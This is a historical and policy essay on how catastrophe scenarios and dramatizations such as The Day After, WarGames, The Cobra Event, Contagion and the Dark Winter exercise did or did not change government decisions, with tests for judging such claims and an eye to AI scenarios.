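# How catastrophe scenarios have changed policy, or failed to, and what follows for AI scenarios

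## What a catastrophe scenario is and what changing policy means

A catastrophe scenario is a detailed account of how a specific disaster could unfold, written or staged before any such disaster has happened. Novelists, officers, scientists and film-makers have put such accounts before governments for more than a century, usually hoping that officials would act. Sometimes a law or a budget followed, but often nothing did, and in a few cases officials acted on a mistaken picture of the danger. People worried about advanced artificial intelligence now use scenarios with the same hope, so it is useful to know how earlier ones affected policy.

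A scenario follows one way an event could unfold, such as an earthquake traced hour by hour, without claiming that this version is the likely one. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, such as a one-in-ten chance of a major earthquake within thirty years. *Practicing Uncertainty*, an ethnographic study of Israel's national preparedness exercise, describes the exercise story as a chosen event that neither repeats the past nor tries to predict the future. A warning can be less detailed than a scenario, since someone can warn of a danger without explaining how it would come about. In a demonstration, people watch a real system do the dangerous thing. For example, an engineer might break into a power company's controls in front of its directors, whereas a written account of the break-in and the blackout that follows would be a scenario.

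Scenarios take three forms. A published scenario describes the disaster in a report, article or book. One example is Annie Jacobsen's *Biological War: A Scenario*, which Liptak, in *Pathogen induced collapse*, calls a frightening look at how ill-prepared "we" are for a biological attack. In a tabletop exercise, officials, or people playing them, decide what to do as a scripted crisis unfolds. *The myth of preparedness* describes British exercises that open with a film of a shopping centre or nightclub in which a bomb explodes. The screen then goes blank, and the participants have to take over. A dramatization tells a catastrophe scenario as a story in a film, television play or novel. It can reach millions of people, whereas an exercise may have a few dozen players.

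### Dangers with no past record

Governments don't need stories to plan for most hazards. Andrew Lakoff, who studies the history of security planning, described the usual method in an essay for the Social Science Research Council after Hurricane Katrina. Officials count illnesses, accidents and deaths across a large population over many years, find the regular rates, and then set up insurance, public works or safety rules to match. This works for house fires but not for an event that has never happened. John Maynard Keynes, in a passage reprinted in *‘We simply do not know’*, distinguished roulette and life expectancy from the prospect of a European war, where he saw no scientific basis for "any calculable probability whatever".

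Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, uses "preparedness" to mean planning for events whose probability nobody can calculate but whose consequences could be catastrophic. Planners imagine such an event in detail to find out what would break if it happened, rather than asking how often it happens.

The technique came out of planning for nuclear war. American doctrine held that deterrence would work only if the enemy believed the United States had concrete plans to fight a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards, so the planner Herman Kahn wrote out possible wars and played them through. Collier and Lakoff's *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival* describes how, in the mid-1950s, the Office of Defense Mobilization kept the locations of about 20,000 factories and the 400 largest power stations on computer tapes, which its staff used to simulate attacks on them.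 One analyst, Walmer Strope, gave Congress the example of a dry dock that could withstand fifty pounds per square inch of blast but drew its power from a plant that could withstand only five, so strengthening the dock was useless. Strope could see this without estimating the chance of war. The best argument for the method is that a scenario can expose a weak link even if no one knows how likely the disaster is.

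Collier's *Enacting catastrophe* (2008) calls this kind of knowledge "enactment" and traces it from civil defence into natural-hazard modelling and terrorism risk assessment. By 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security had chosen fifteen disaster scenarios for their plausibility and scale, including an anthrax attack, a flu pandemic and a major earthquake. It used them to draw up a list of tasks to assign to agencies. The same scenarios then served as scripts for exercises. Penn State's *What Are Scenarios?* lists some for private companies, based on the department's chlorine tank explosion and major hurricane scenarios.

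Scenarios also serve to persuade. Lakoff's *Unprepared* recounts how a group of American scientists and security officials tried in the 1990s to interest the government in the threat of biological attack. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox, conceded that the likelihood of a smallpox attack was small, "but were it to occur it would be a real catastrophe." The group was competing for attention with nuclear proliferation, the Y2K bug and the rise of China, and a mass biological attack had never occurred. Describing what would happen did not make officials share the group's urgency, so its members staged an exercise, Dark Winter, in 2001.

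Designing an exercise to find weaknesses can conflict with designing it to persuade people. In Cultural Anthropology's *The Generic Biothreat, or, How We Became Unprepared*, Lakoff argues that exercises "authorize knowledge claims in the absence of actual events". Players come away feeling that they have learned how the disaster goes, when part of what they have seen is the scriptwriter's assumptions. Lakoff also criticizes what planners leave out. Someone who asks only whether a city is ready for a hurricane will look at evacuation plans and hospital capacity, but not at how many residents are poor or uninsured.

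### Four levels of official action

Much of the disagreement about scenarios comes from people meaning different things by "it changed policy." Official action has four levels: attention, stated position, formal decision and implementation. Suppose a hydrologist publishes a scenario in which an old dam fails above a city.

- Attention: the minister reads it on a train, asks for a briefing and never mentions it again.
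- Stated position: the minister tells parliament that old dams are a national danger, and no bill follows.
- Formal decision, meaning a law, an order or a budget: parliament requires yearly inspections, and nobody hires the inspectors.
- Implementation: inspectors visit every dam and crews repair the weak ones, though only a flood will show whether the repairs were the right ones.

Political scientists make similar distinctions. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, treats getting an issue onto the agenda, adopting a policy and carrying it out as separate stages, because issues drop out at each one. A study by Øvald, included in Signé's review, finds that a burst of attention tends to produce a commitment rather than a finished proposal. Different people then have to bargain and build coalitions to turn the commitment into law.

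Attention is the easiest level to measure, which is one reason claims of influence often rest on it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) measured attention to epidemics by counting mentions of diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. No comparable count exists for implementation, which someone has to check directly.

### Two theories of how policy changes

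John Kingdon built his theory from interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy, and published it in 1984. He saw three streams that run more or less independently, and doubted that governments make policy by noticing a problem, searching for answers and then choosing one. In the problem stream, statistics, complaints about existing programmes and sudden events help draw officials' attention to some conditions over others. In the policy stream, analysts and campaigners work up proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. A change can pass in a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs as people who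 spend considerable time, energy and resources on bringing the streams together.

Policy change depends heavily on timing, and most opportunities for it pass without action. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist beforehand.

If Kingdon is right, a scenario on its own contributes only to the problem stream. An author who only describes a disaster should expect attention and perhaps a speech. A formal decision becomes possible if the author also has a draft bill and the politics are favourable. A good scenario may also go unread for years and then matter a great deal when a policy window opens for reasons the author did not influence. Public attention to a subject also doesn't draw legislators to every aspect of it. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff of AI on social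 media and in Congress, which found that public attention drew legislators' attention when people discussed AI's economic effects but not when they discussed its ethics.

A known weakness of the theory is its loose terms, which let a historian describe almost any success as streams meeting and almost any failure as streams missing each other. The theory works better as a list of things to check, such as whether there was a proposal and who wanted it, than as a law that a case could refute.

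Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea of a focusing event. Kingdon had said that problems often need a push, which could come from a crisis, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. In *After Disaster*, he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His 2019 working paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposes dropping symbols and personal experience from the definition because neither happens at a particular time and place.

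The two definitions treat scenarios differently. Under Kingdon's, a film that leaves a president shaken counts as a personal experience, which can be enough to push a problem forward. Birkland's definition of a focusing event excludes that experience. It also excludes exercises, because their organisers choose the date and nobody is harmed. Birkland's theory suggests that a scenario is most likely to change policy after a real disaster, when officials are looking for an explanation and a remedy and somebody has already written both down. The cases that could show which account is right are policy decisions that followed a scenario when no real disaster had happened around the same time.

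Real disasters often fail to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. They contrast it with school shootings, which fill the agenda but seldom produce laws because each camp promotes its own account of the problem. Corbin reports in *Lessons Learned After Disaster?* that Congress has tended to pay for rebuilding after hurricanes without changing the rules. Katrina was an exception. White House investigators made 125 recommendations, and Corbin found many of their points on shelter and housing in the reform act that became law in October 2006, two years after an exercise about a fictional hurricane named Pam. Corbin compared reports with the text of a law, so the finding covers only formal decisions.

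Slow dangers don't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19, despite its effect on Congress and the press, was not a classic focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. A scenario may have an advantage over a real slow danger, because its author can present months of accumulating evidence in a single evening.

### Plans that reassure

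Officials may also respond to an imagined disaster with paperwork. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke examines plans for nuclear meltdowns, giant oil spills and nuclear attack, and calls them "fantasy documents". Clarke thinks they have no chance of working and survive because they give the organisation and the public a symbol of control. Oil companies had clean-up plans for Prince William Sound before the Exxon Valdez ran aground there, but Clarke found the strategies in them unrealistic. Clarke and Perrow found the same at the Shoreham nuclear power station, where planners had little or no experience to draw on and the organisation used its plans to justify a risky system to itself and to outsiders.

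Clarke's argument about plans also extends to what people do with scenarios. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, applies it to "lessons learned" reports, which often exist to prove that someone in authority has done something. The argument can also apply to exercises. *Waiting on standby*, a study of Switzerland's civil protection service, found that the service had so few serious disasters to respond to that training and exercises had become its main activity.

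One objection is that the usual lesson of a successful simulation, as Lakoff notes, is "we are not prepared", which does not reassure the players. But an exercise can alarm its players and still lead everyone else who hears about it to assume that the government has the matter in hand. Clarke's suspicion is therefore hard to settle from what participants say afterwards. Settling it requires checking what exists a year later that did not exist before, such as vaccine in a warehouse or staff on a payroll.

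### Which scenarios people remember

All of this is harder to judge because nobody has kept a full list of catastrophe scenarios and what became of them. People remember a scenario when action followed it or when the disaster came. Liptak opens the review of Jacobsen's book with an anecdote read years earlier, in which the novel *The Cobra Event* so disturbed President Clinton that he began asking officials about the country's biological defences. People don't tell such anecdotes about thrillers that presidents forgot. *Scenario Planners Predicted The New Orleans Disaster* (Steins, 2005) repeated a magazine's verdict on Hurricane Katrina: "Everyone knew what was coming; they just failed to act on it." The planners look prophetic partly because a hurricane arrived. Most of the other catastrophes on the government's list of fifteen had not happened, and their scenarios drew no such headlines.

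Researchers can repeat the bias without meaning to. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) studied how to communicate about catastrophic risk by interviewing experts who had brought nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change to public attention. Their advice is useful, but all of them had been heard, and others may have done the same things and been ignored.

Invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose writers and planners produce 200 scenarios and official action follows 10 of them, or 5 per cent. People remember 8 of those 10 and 5 of the other 190. A historian who collects the remembered cases finds 8 successes among 13 scenarios, or about 62 per cent. Some of the 10 successes may also be cases where the government would have acted anyway. Birkland admits a related difficulty with disasters, since nobody can tell how "focal" an event was until its effects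 have played out. Finding the true rate for scenarios requires looking for the ones that officials saw and ignored, which few people had a reason to record.

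## Testing whether a film or novel changed a leader's decision

The claims of influence that people repeat most often involve one powerful person and one story. Ronald Reagan is said to have softened towards the Soviet Union after watching a television film about nuclear war, and Bill Clinton to have stockpiled vaccines after reading a thriller about a virus. Such claims are easier to check than most because presidents and ministers leave diaries and directives, and their colleagues talk to journalists. There is enough evidence to test four of them: *The Day After* and Reagan's nuclear policy, *WarGames* and a 1984 directive on computer security, *The Cobra Event* and Clinton's spending on biological defence, and *Contagion* and Britain's purchase of Covid vaccines.

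### Six tests

1. Did anyone record at the time that the leader saw or read the story? A diary entry from that week is better than an aide's memory twenty years later. When Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about advanced AI, he settled this question and none of the others.
2. Did the decision come afterwards? The date when work began matters as well as the date of signature, since officials may have spent two years drafting a directive before a president signs it.
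3. Does the decision match what is particular to the story? If a film shows a flooded city running out of insulin, a new insulin reserve is a close match. A bigger budget for emergency planning is a loose one, because almost any disaster film could have prompted it.
4. Do papers from the time give the story as a reason?
5. What else was pushing the leader in the same direction?
6. Would the decision probably have come anyway? A story can still have mattered if it brought the decision forward by a year or made it larger, but that is a smaller claim.

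The answers differ in how much they prove. Evidence that a story mattered is strong if it would be much more likely to exist if the story had mattered than if it had not. Invented numbers for the fourth test show how this works. Officials prefer to put respectable reasons on paper, so if a film did move a minister, a memo would mention it perhaps one time in five. If the film had no effect, a memo might still credit it one time in a hundred. Someone who initially thought the claim 20 per cent likely should then raise that to 83 per cent on finding such a memo, but lower it only to 17 per cent on finding none. A missing memo is therefore weak evidence against the film's influence. A good anecdote told years later is also only weak evidence for it, because people enjoy telling such stories whether or not the film mattered.

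### Reagan and *The Day After*

*The Day After* follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear war. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million Americans, whose reactions researchers studied separately. Reagan had already watched a tape of it at Camp David on the morning of 10 October, according to his diary entry for that day (Reagan, 1983).

Retellings often have Reagan watching *The Day After* on the night of its broadcast, with the rest of the country. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for that Sunday does not mention the film. It covers Israeli air raids near Beirut, missing Nancy, and an Errol Flynn film, *Robin Hood*, which he had watched that afternoon.

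In the October entry Reagan called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed." He could see why ABC had not yet sold any of its 25 advertising slots. He couldn't tell whether the film would help the "anti nukes", but his own reaction was "one of our having to do all we can to have a ..." and to see that there was never a nuclear war. David Craig, who has written a book on the film, argues that it was influential. In *‘The Day After’* (2023), he quotes the words about depression but leaves out the sentence about the deterrent. Read with that sentence, the entry suggests that the film upset Reagan and gave him a reason to keep his policy.

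By the week of the broadcast, Reagan had a plan for using the film. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, he called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over". George Shultz, the secretary of state, would go on ABC straight after the broadcast and say that the film showed why the administration should carry on as before. Gizmodo Australia quotes Shultz as telling the audience that the film portrayed the fact that "nuclear war is simply not acceptable", and that this fact had been the basis of American policy for decades.

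The decision most open to the film's influence was whether to deploy new American medium-range missiles in Western Europe. NATO had planned the deployment since 1979, and the anti-nuclear movement wanted to stop it. As Craig acknowledges, the Pershing missiles still went to Europe after the broadcast.

The argument for influence therefore rests on what Reagan did later. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that Reagan turned from confrontation to conciliation in January 1984, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow. If that date is right, Gorbachev cannot have caused the turn, and something in the autumn of 1983 may have. Fischer pointed to several shocks, including the film. Craig also lists several events but gives the film more weight. Before the film, Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a missile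 shield. By early 1984 he was telling audiences that "we're all God's children".

Between September and November 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a suicide bomber killed American marines in Beirut, and a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed the Soviet military, which feared a real attack. These events came so close together that their order can't show which of them mattered, so it is more useful to check whether Reagan's new outlook matched what the film had shown him.

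*The Day After* did not match the change in Reagan's outlook well. The new part of his outlook was the idea that Soviet leaders were afraid of the United States. On 18 November 1983 he wrote that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended it. He and Shultz had just discussed bringing in a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help set up "some channels". The film is about what the bombs do to Kansas, and its makers took care not to blame the Soviets for the war, so a viewer would learn little from it about Soviet leaders' fears.

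The war scare is a better explanation. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that, after weighing the intelligence reports on it, Reagan thought the Soviets might be "scared of us & think we are a threat" and wanted to explore this with them "face to face". His administration had at first dismissed the scare, so the scare explains his later diplomacy better than his diary entry of 18 November, which describes a discussion with only Shultz.

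Reagan had been briefed on the Pentagon's war plans before he saw the film, although another retelling says the film led him to them. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* dates his first full briefing to 26 February 1982. The outline for that session included an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans without civil defence. On 18 November 1983, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed him on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he called "a most sobering experience". He noted the same day that the chiefs had been working on the plan for two years, in reply to a request he had made in October 1981. Craig quotes Reagan comparing the sequence of events in the November briefing with the film's, but the comparison is not in Reagan's diary entry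 for that day.

The same collection includes an account of Proud Prophet, a Pentagon war game held in mid-1983. Weinberger and Vessey followed standard policy in the game and set off a simulated nuclear war that killed half a billion people in the first exchanges. The strategist Paul Bracken argues that the game sobered the administration. This makes it a serious alternative to the film as an explanation, but Reagan is known to have seen the film, and nobody knows whether Weinberger ever told him about the game.

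Reagan might have sought arms control without the film. He had hated nuclear weapons for years before he became president and wanted to abolish them. In November 1981 he offered to cancel the new missiles for Europe if Moscow scrapped its own medium-range ones, a proposal known as the zero option, and the treaty of December 1987 removed both sides' missiles of that kind. An essay in War on the Rocks credits that treaty to Reagan's ambition, the bureaucratic skill of his adviser Paul Nitze, and Gorbachev's own wish to cut nuclear weapons. The film may have strengthened a feeling Reagan already had, but no one has yet found a decision he made because of it.

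### *WarGames* and the computer security directive

There is a better case that *WarGames* influenced Reagan, although it is a much lighter film. In it, a teenager looking for computer games dials into the machine that runs North America's air defences and nearly starts a world war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts the film's effect in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), partly reposted on the Cyber Security Caucus blog. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. The following Wednesday, he met his national security advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss arms talks. He put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, described the plot at length and asked Vessey, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey said he would look into it.

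The main source for the rest of the chain is Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, which MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* quotes at length. Vessey's staff sent the question to Don Latham, an assistant secretary of defence who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham answered quickly, and a week after the meeting Vessey told the president that the problem was "much worse than you think." Kaplan writes that the question set off a string of memos, studies and working groups. Fifteen months later these led to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

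This account rests partly on memory, since Kaplan used interviews with participants as well as documents from the Reagan Library. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room at Camp David, separately told MEL Magazine about the screening and said that Reagan later raised the film with members of Congress. Weinberg also remembers Nancy Reagan breaking the silence after the film with "Could that really happen?", so accounts now attribute almost the same question to two people, four days apart. Perhaps both asked it. Either way, the evidence that Reagan saw the film is strong, but the link between Vessey's answer and the directive is less certain.

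A declassified CIA file, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), offers some evidence on that link. It is an early draft of the directive with a routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. Ken de Graffenreid, a member of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and the NSA prepared its draft. A CIA officer noted on the sheet that the draft now covered computers as well, that this significantly changed the scope of the old policy, and that the NSA's part in it was controversial.

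One would expect someone to add computers to a policy about telephone and radio links if *WarGames* had prompted the work, but also if an agency wanted authority over more of the government's machines. The officer also complained that an earlier directive on telecommunications, NSDD-97, had gone out without proper consultation, so the White House was already revising policy in this area. Neither the draft nor the sheet mentions the film.

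The final text doesn't settle the motive either. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) cites advances in microelectronics and the threat from hostile intelligence services, followed by terrorists and criminals. The declassified paragraphs don't mention curious teenagers. But the work was to begin with computers "connected to telecommunications transmissions systems", the kind the boy in the film dials into. A memo from the summer of 1983 tying Vessey's answer to de Graffenreid's group would document a chain of events that is now only plausible.

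Some revision would probably have come without *WarGames*, since computers and telephone networks were merging. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (June 1985), the GAO found the directive in line with the main recommendations of a House subcommittee on computer security. But Congress is hard to treat as a separate cause, because committees watched clips from the film at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, according to Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine.

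The directive also had effects outside the White House. Latham had put the NSA in charge of security for computers in government and beyond. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who didn't trust a spy agency with that role, wrote a bill denying it the power, and Congress passed it. The directive's main committee, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, gave federal agencies guidance on securing office computers in *NTISSAM COMPUSEC/1-87* (1987), so MEL Magazine goes too far in concluding that the committee never came into being.

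The film drew on a warning that officials had already heard. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had been telling the Defense Department for years that outsiders could break into its machines, and according to Bankston the department ignored him. Ware then advised the screenwriters. He told one of them, Lawrence Lasker, that the supposedly sealed systems often accepted outside connections so that officers could work from home at weekends. Lasker's parents had been friends of the Reagans, and he arranged the Camp David screening by ringing the First Lady's office. The president then asked about the risk Ware had described, and Pentagon staff could not ignore the question.

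Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's mind about nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, and says Reagan held those views before any of the Camp David screenings. Weinberg is loyal to Reagan, but Reagan's diary supports his account in the case of *The Day After*. He does not make the same denial about computer security.

### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

In Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event*, a mad scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. Crowley recounts in *Germs*, a review of a book on biological weapons, that a molecular biologist urged Clinton to read the novel in 1997 at Renaissance Weekend, a gathering of prominent people in South Carolina. The anecdote about the novel's effect on Clinton has better early support than most such anecdotes, because it was in print while the policy was new. In November 1998, MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* attacked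 the government for preparing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on what it called an exaggerated response to a work of fiction, citing a *New York Times* report from that August.

The scholar Martha Crenshaw, whom Time quotes, wrote in 2006 that Clinton met with scientists and cabinet members in April 1998 to discuss bioterrorism "as a result of having read" the novel.

Clinton gave a longer list of causes when two *New York Times* reporters asked him on 21 January 1999 how he had become interested (Clinton 1999, *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*). He began with terrorist attacks: the first bombing of the World Trade Center, the nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, Oklahoma City and the embassies in Africa. He then cited the size of the old Soviet chemical and biological programmes. He mentioned novels only after these, remarking that "sometimes people with an imagination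 are not wrong". *The Cobra Event* had especially interested him because Preston's sources "seemed fairly credible to me". After that he mentioned scientists on the human genome project and a group of experts who had spent a long session with him the year before.

Clinton was also worried about terrorists with terrible weapons before the book came out, though the novel may have drawn his attention to biological weapons. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had been teasing him that day about having started on the subject six years earlier, in about 1993, when nobody around him had thought about it.

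The next day, in *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences*, Clinton (1999) thanked Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist, for bringing the panel of experts together. He joked that this had given him people to cite, so "nobody thought I was just reading too many novels late at night." In 1998 he had obtained a 39 per cent increase from Congress for defence against chemical and biological weapons, which helped pay for the first civilian stockpile of medicines against such attacks. He was now asking for nearly $1.4 billion, more than double the amount two years earlier.

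The joke is good evidence that Clinton felt he could cite a panel in public as his reason, but not a thriller. Judged by documents from the time, this is the strongest of the four cases, because Clinton himself named the book within about a year of the decision, though only as one influence among many.

The panel was not fully independent of the novel. A history of bioterrorism policy on a University of Pittsburgh site repeats a report that Lederberg had advised Preston and persuaded him to replace anthrax with a less plausible engineered superbug. If so, Lederberg helped to write the book that stirred Clinton's fears and then confirmed those fears himself, though that does not make his advice wrong.

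The budget only partly matches the novel. Clinton told the reporters that he was most interested in containing biological agents quickly, and he described a terrorist hiring "a genius scientist" to alter anthrax so that known treatments failed, which is close to Preston's plot. But most of the money went to more ordinary measures, such as training firefighters and buying medicines, which experts on known diseases would have recommended anyway. In the speech, Clinton called the training an "ongoing effort" that the new money was accelerating. Spending would probably have risen without the novel, though perhaps later or with less of the money going to biology.

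### Hancock and *Contagion*

Matt Hancock was Britain's health secretary when the country bought its Covid vaccines. BBC News' *Covid* reported that in February 2021 he told LBC Radio he had learned two things from the 2011 film *Contagion*. The first was that demand for a vaccine would be huge, so he had insisted on two doses for every adult. The second was that the greatest stress would come after approval, in "a huge row about the order of priority", so he had asked for advice on priority early and published it. He added that the film was not his "primary" source.

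The match with the film is closer here than in any of the other cases. In *Contagion*, scientists develop a vaccine, there are too few doses, and the authorities ration them by a kind of lottery. ITV News' *Covid* (2021) quoted an unnamed former health department adviser, who told Sky News that Hancock "would keep referring to the end of the film" while buying vaccines. The adviser recalled that Hancock had expected "an almighty global scramble".

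Both men were speaking when the vaccination programme was already a success. Bush (2021), in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, argued that the film was the only convenient answer Hancock had. For most of 2020, Hancock had been one of a handful of ministers who trusted that a vaccine would arrive, while colleagues thought him ridiculous. Saying so would have embarrassed the prime minister, so it was safer to credit a film. Bush did not call the answer untrue, but Hancock would have had reason to give it even if the film had hardly mattered.

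Hancock gave a fuller account of the purchase to the public inquiry into the pandemic. In *Sixth Witness Statement of Matt Hancock*, Hancock (2024) said that on 28 January 2020 the chief medical officer presented a reasonable worst case in which 820,000 people in the United Kingdom might die. Hancock believed a disaster on that scale would justify the government spending a huge amount on a vaccine. The documented reason for the spending was therefore the government's own catastrophe scenario.

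On 22 April 2020 officials recommended working with the American company Merck, Oxford University's usual partner, to make the university's vaccine. Hancock objected that Britain could only "expect" access to the first batches. He feared a scramble and thought the United States might use its own laws to claim doses made there. He told Sir John Bell at Oxford that he couldn't agree, and AstraZeneca replaced Merck. AstraZeneca first proposed enough vaccine for 30 million people, but Hancock held out for 100 million doses. He told LBC that the film had made him fear scarcity after a vaccine was approved, but he doesn't give the film as a reason for refusing Merck or for the size of the order.

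Hancock may also be claiming too much credit. In the *Spectator*, Katy Balls reported that he sent Downing Street a draft of the first AstraZeneca contract, and that Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and aides to the prime minister spotted the supply problem there. An official told her that Vallance "was responsible for that Oxford deal." If the official is right, a film that only Hancock talked about cannot explain that part of the contract.

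Hancock has a better case on the number of doses. He says some members of the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought the vaccines, wanted to order only enough for the most vulnerable. Officials assumed in a briefing for the meeting of 19 June 2020 that Britain would vaccinate 30 to 50 million people. That would take 60 to 100 million doses at two each, so the order he signed was at the top of their range. A minister who cared less might have ordered only 60 million. Hancock said he chose the larger number because almost everyone would want or need a vaccine that worked. He had held that view since April, when a survey found that only about 5 per cent of people had caught the virus.

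Hancock also had official advice available on who should be vaccinated first. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises ministers on who should receive vaccines, gave interim advice on 12 June after an early request from him. It based priority on clinical need, whereas the film used a lottery. If *Contagion* contributed here, it was by making Hancock ask early.

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* attributes the success of the vaccines to a wide collaboration, including Britain's research base, the Taskforce, a regulator willing to work in new ways and a government prepared to pay before it knew what would work. Hancock's memory of *Contagion* could account for only a small part of that success. Nobody has produced a note from 2020 in which he mentions the film, and such a note would be stronger evidence of its influence than everything he and the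 adviser said afterwards.

### Questions that officials could already answer

In the two better-supported cases, *WarGames* and *The Cobra Event*, the leader asked people who knew the subject about the story, and they already had an answer. Latham could reply to Vessey quickly because he knew how the NSA broke into other people's systems. Lederberg could assemble a panel because he and others had worried about biological weapons for years, and Clinton's government already had training programmes that more money would speed up. This fits Kingdon's view that a problem needs a ready proposal.

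It also helped that the question was factual. A president can ask whether something could really happen without committing himself to anything, but once his own general says yes, officials have to respond. *The Day After* raised no such question for Reagan. Nobody in the Pentagon doubted that nuclear weapons would destroy Kansas, and his administration had already rejected the remedy the film's admirers wanted, a halt to the new missiles.

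Experts had often put the problem into the story themselves. Ware did so for *WarGames*, and Lederberg reportedly did for *The Cobra Event*. Ian Lipkin, the epidemiologist who advised on *Contagion*, said its makers hoped it might prevent a pandemic. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that many scientists take part to frighten the public into supporting a cause. He calls this "The WarGames Effect". A leader who asks specialists about such a story is likely to hear that it is sound, because specialists supplied its facts.

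This makes influence harder to prove, because stories seem to work best where officials have an answer ready, and those officials might have acted without the story. In such cases, a film can plausibly make an old concern a higher priority. One test is to compare how long the concern had gone without action with how soon work began after the leader's question. Ware's warnings had gone without action for years, and the group rewriting the 1977 directive met within twelve weeks. The comparison is less informative for Clinton because he had been pressing the subject since about 1993.

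| Test | *The Day After* | *WarGames* | *The Cobra Event* | *Contagion* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure on record at the time | Yes, in Reagan's diary | Probably; Kaplan cites library documents, and an aide who was there remembers it | Yes, in press reports from 1998 | No, only recollections from 2021 |
| Decision came afterwards | Softer speeches did; the missile deployment went ahead | Yes, with drafting under way within twelve weeks | Yes, though Clinton's interest was older | Yes |
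| Match with the story | Weak | Fairly close: computers on phone lines | Partial | Close: enough doses and an early priority list |
| Story given as a reason in papers from the time | No; Reagan drew support for deterrence | None known | Yes, by Clinton in January 1999, among other reasons | None known |
| Main rival causes | Older anti-nuclear views, the war scare, Shultz, Gorbachev | Merging technologies, the NSA's ambitions | Terrorist attacks, Soviet programmes, scientists' advice | The official worst case, Vallance, the survey of infections |
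| Would have come anyway | Probably | Some revision would; its timing and scope are uncertain | Probably, perhaps later or smaller | A large order was likely; its full size is uncertain |
| Verdict | Held Reagan's attention; no decision traced to it | Probably hastened or widened a formal decision | Contributed to a formal decision, as one cause of several | Possible but unproven |

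## Choosing the catastrophe and setting its numbers

A leader asking whether a disaster could happen needs only a yes or no, but the officials who then have to buy vaccine need to know how much to buy. If the disaster has never happened, they may take that number from a scenario. The scenario's author chooses the disaster, the size of the initial blow and how fast the damage spreads. In Dark Winter, the smallpox exercise of June 2001, changing the number of people each patient infects raises the outbreak from 81,000 new cases to 3 million. The uncertain quantity in the dispute over nuclear winter was the amount of smoke.

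### Three meetings in a dark winter

Dark Winter ran for two days at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had the idea. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins designed it with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a research organisation. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) lists twelve players, all current or former senior government or military officials. The former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Judith Miller, one of the two reporters who had interviewed Clinton about bioterrorism in 1999, played a journalist.

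The choice of smallpox determined much of the outcome. The disease kills about 30 per cent of those who catch it and passes from person to person. It had no treatment, but there was a good vaccine. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972 and held about 12 million doses for 280 million people. Players in such an exercise were bound to run short of vaccine and conclude that the country needed more. An anthrax scenario would have led them towards antibiotics, because anthrax doesn't spread between people. Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, doubts that smallpox would make an effective weapon, since the virus survives poorly outside the body and spreads mostly through close contact.

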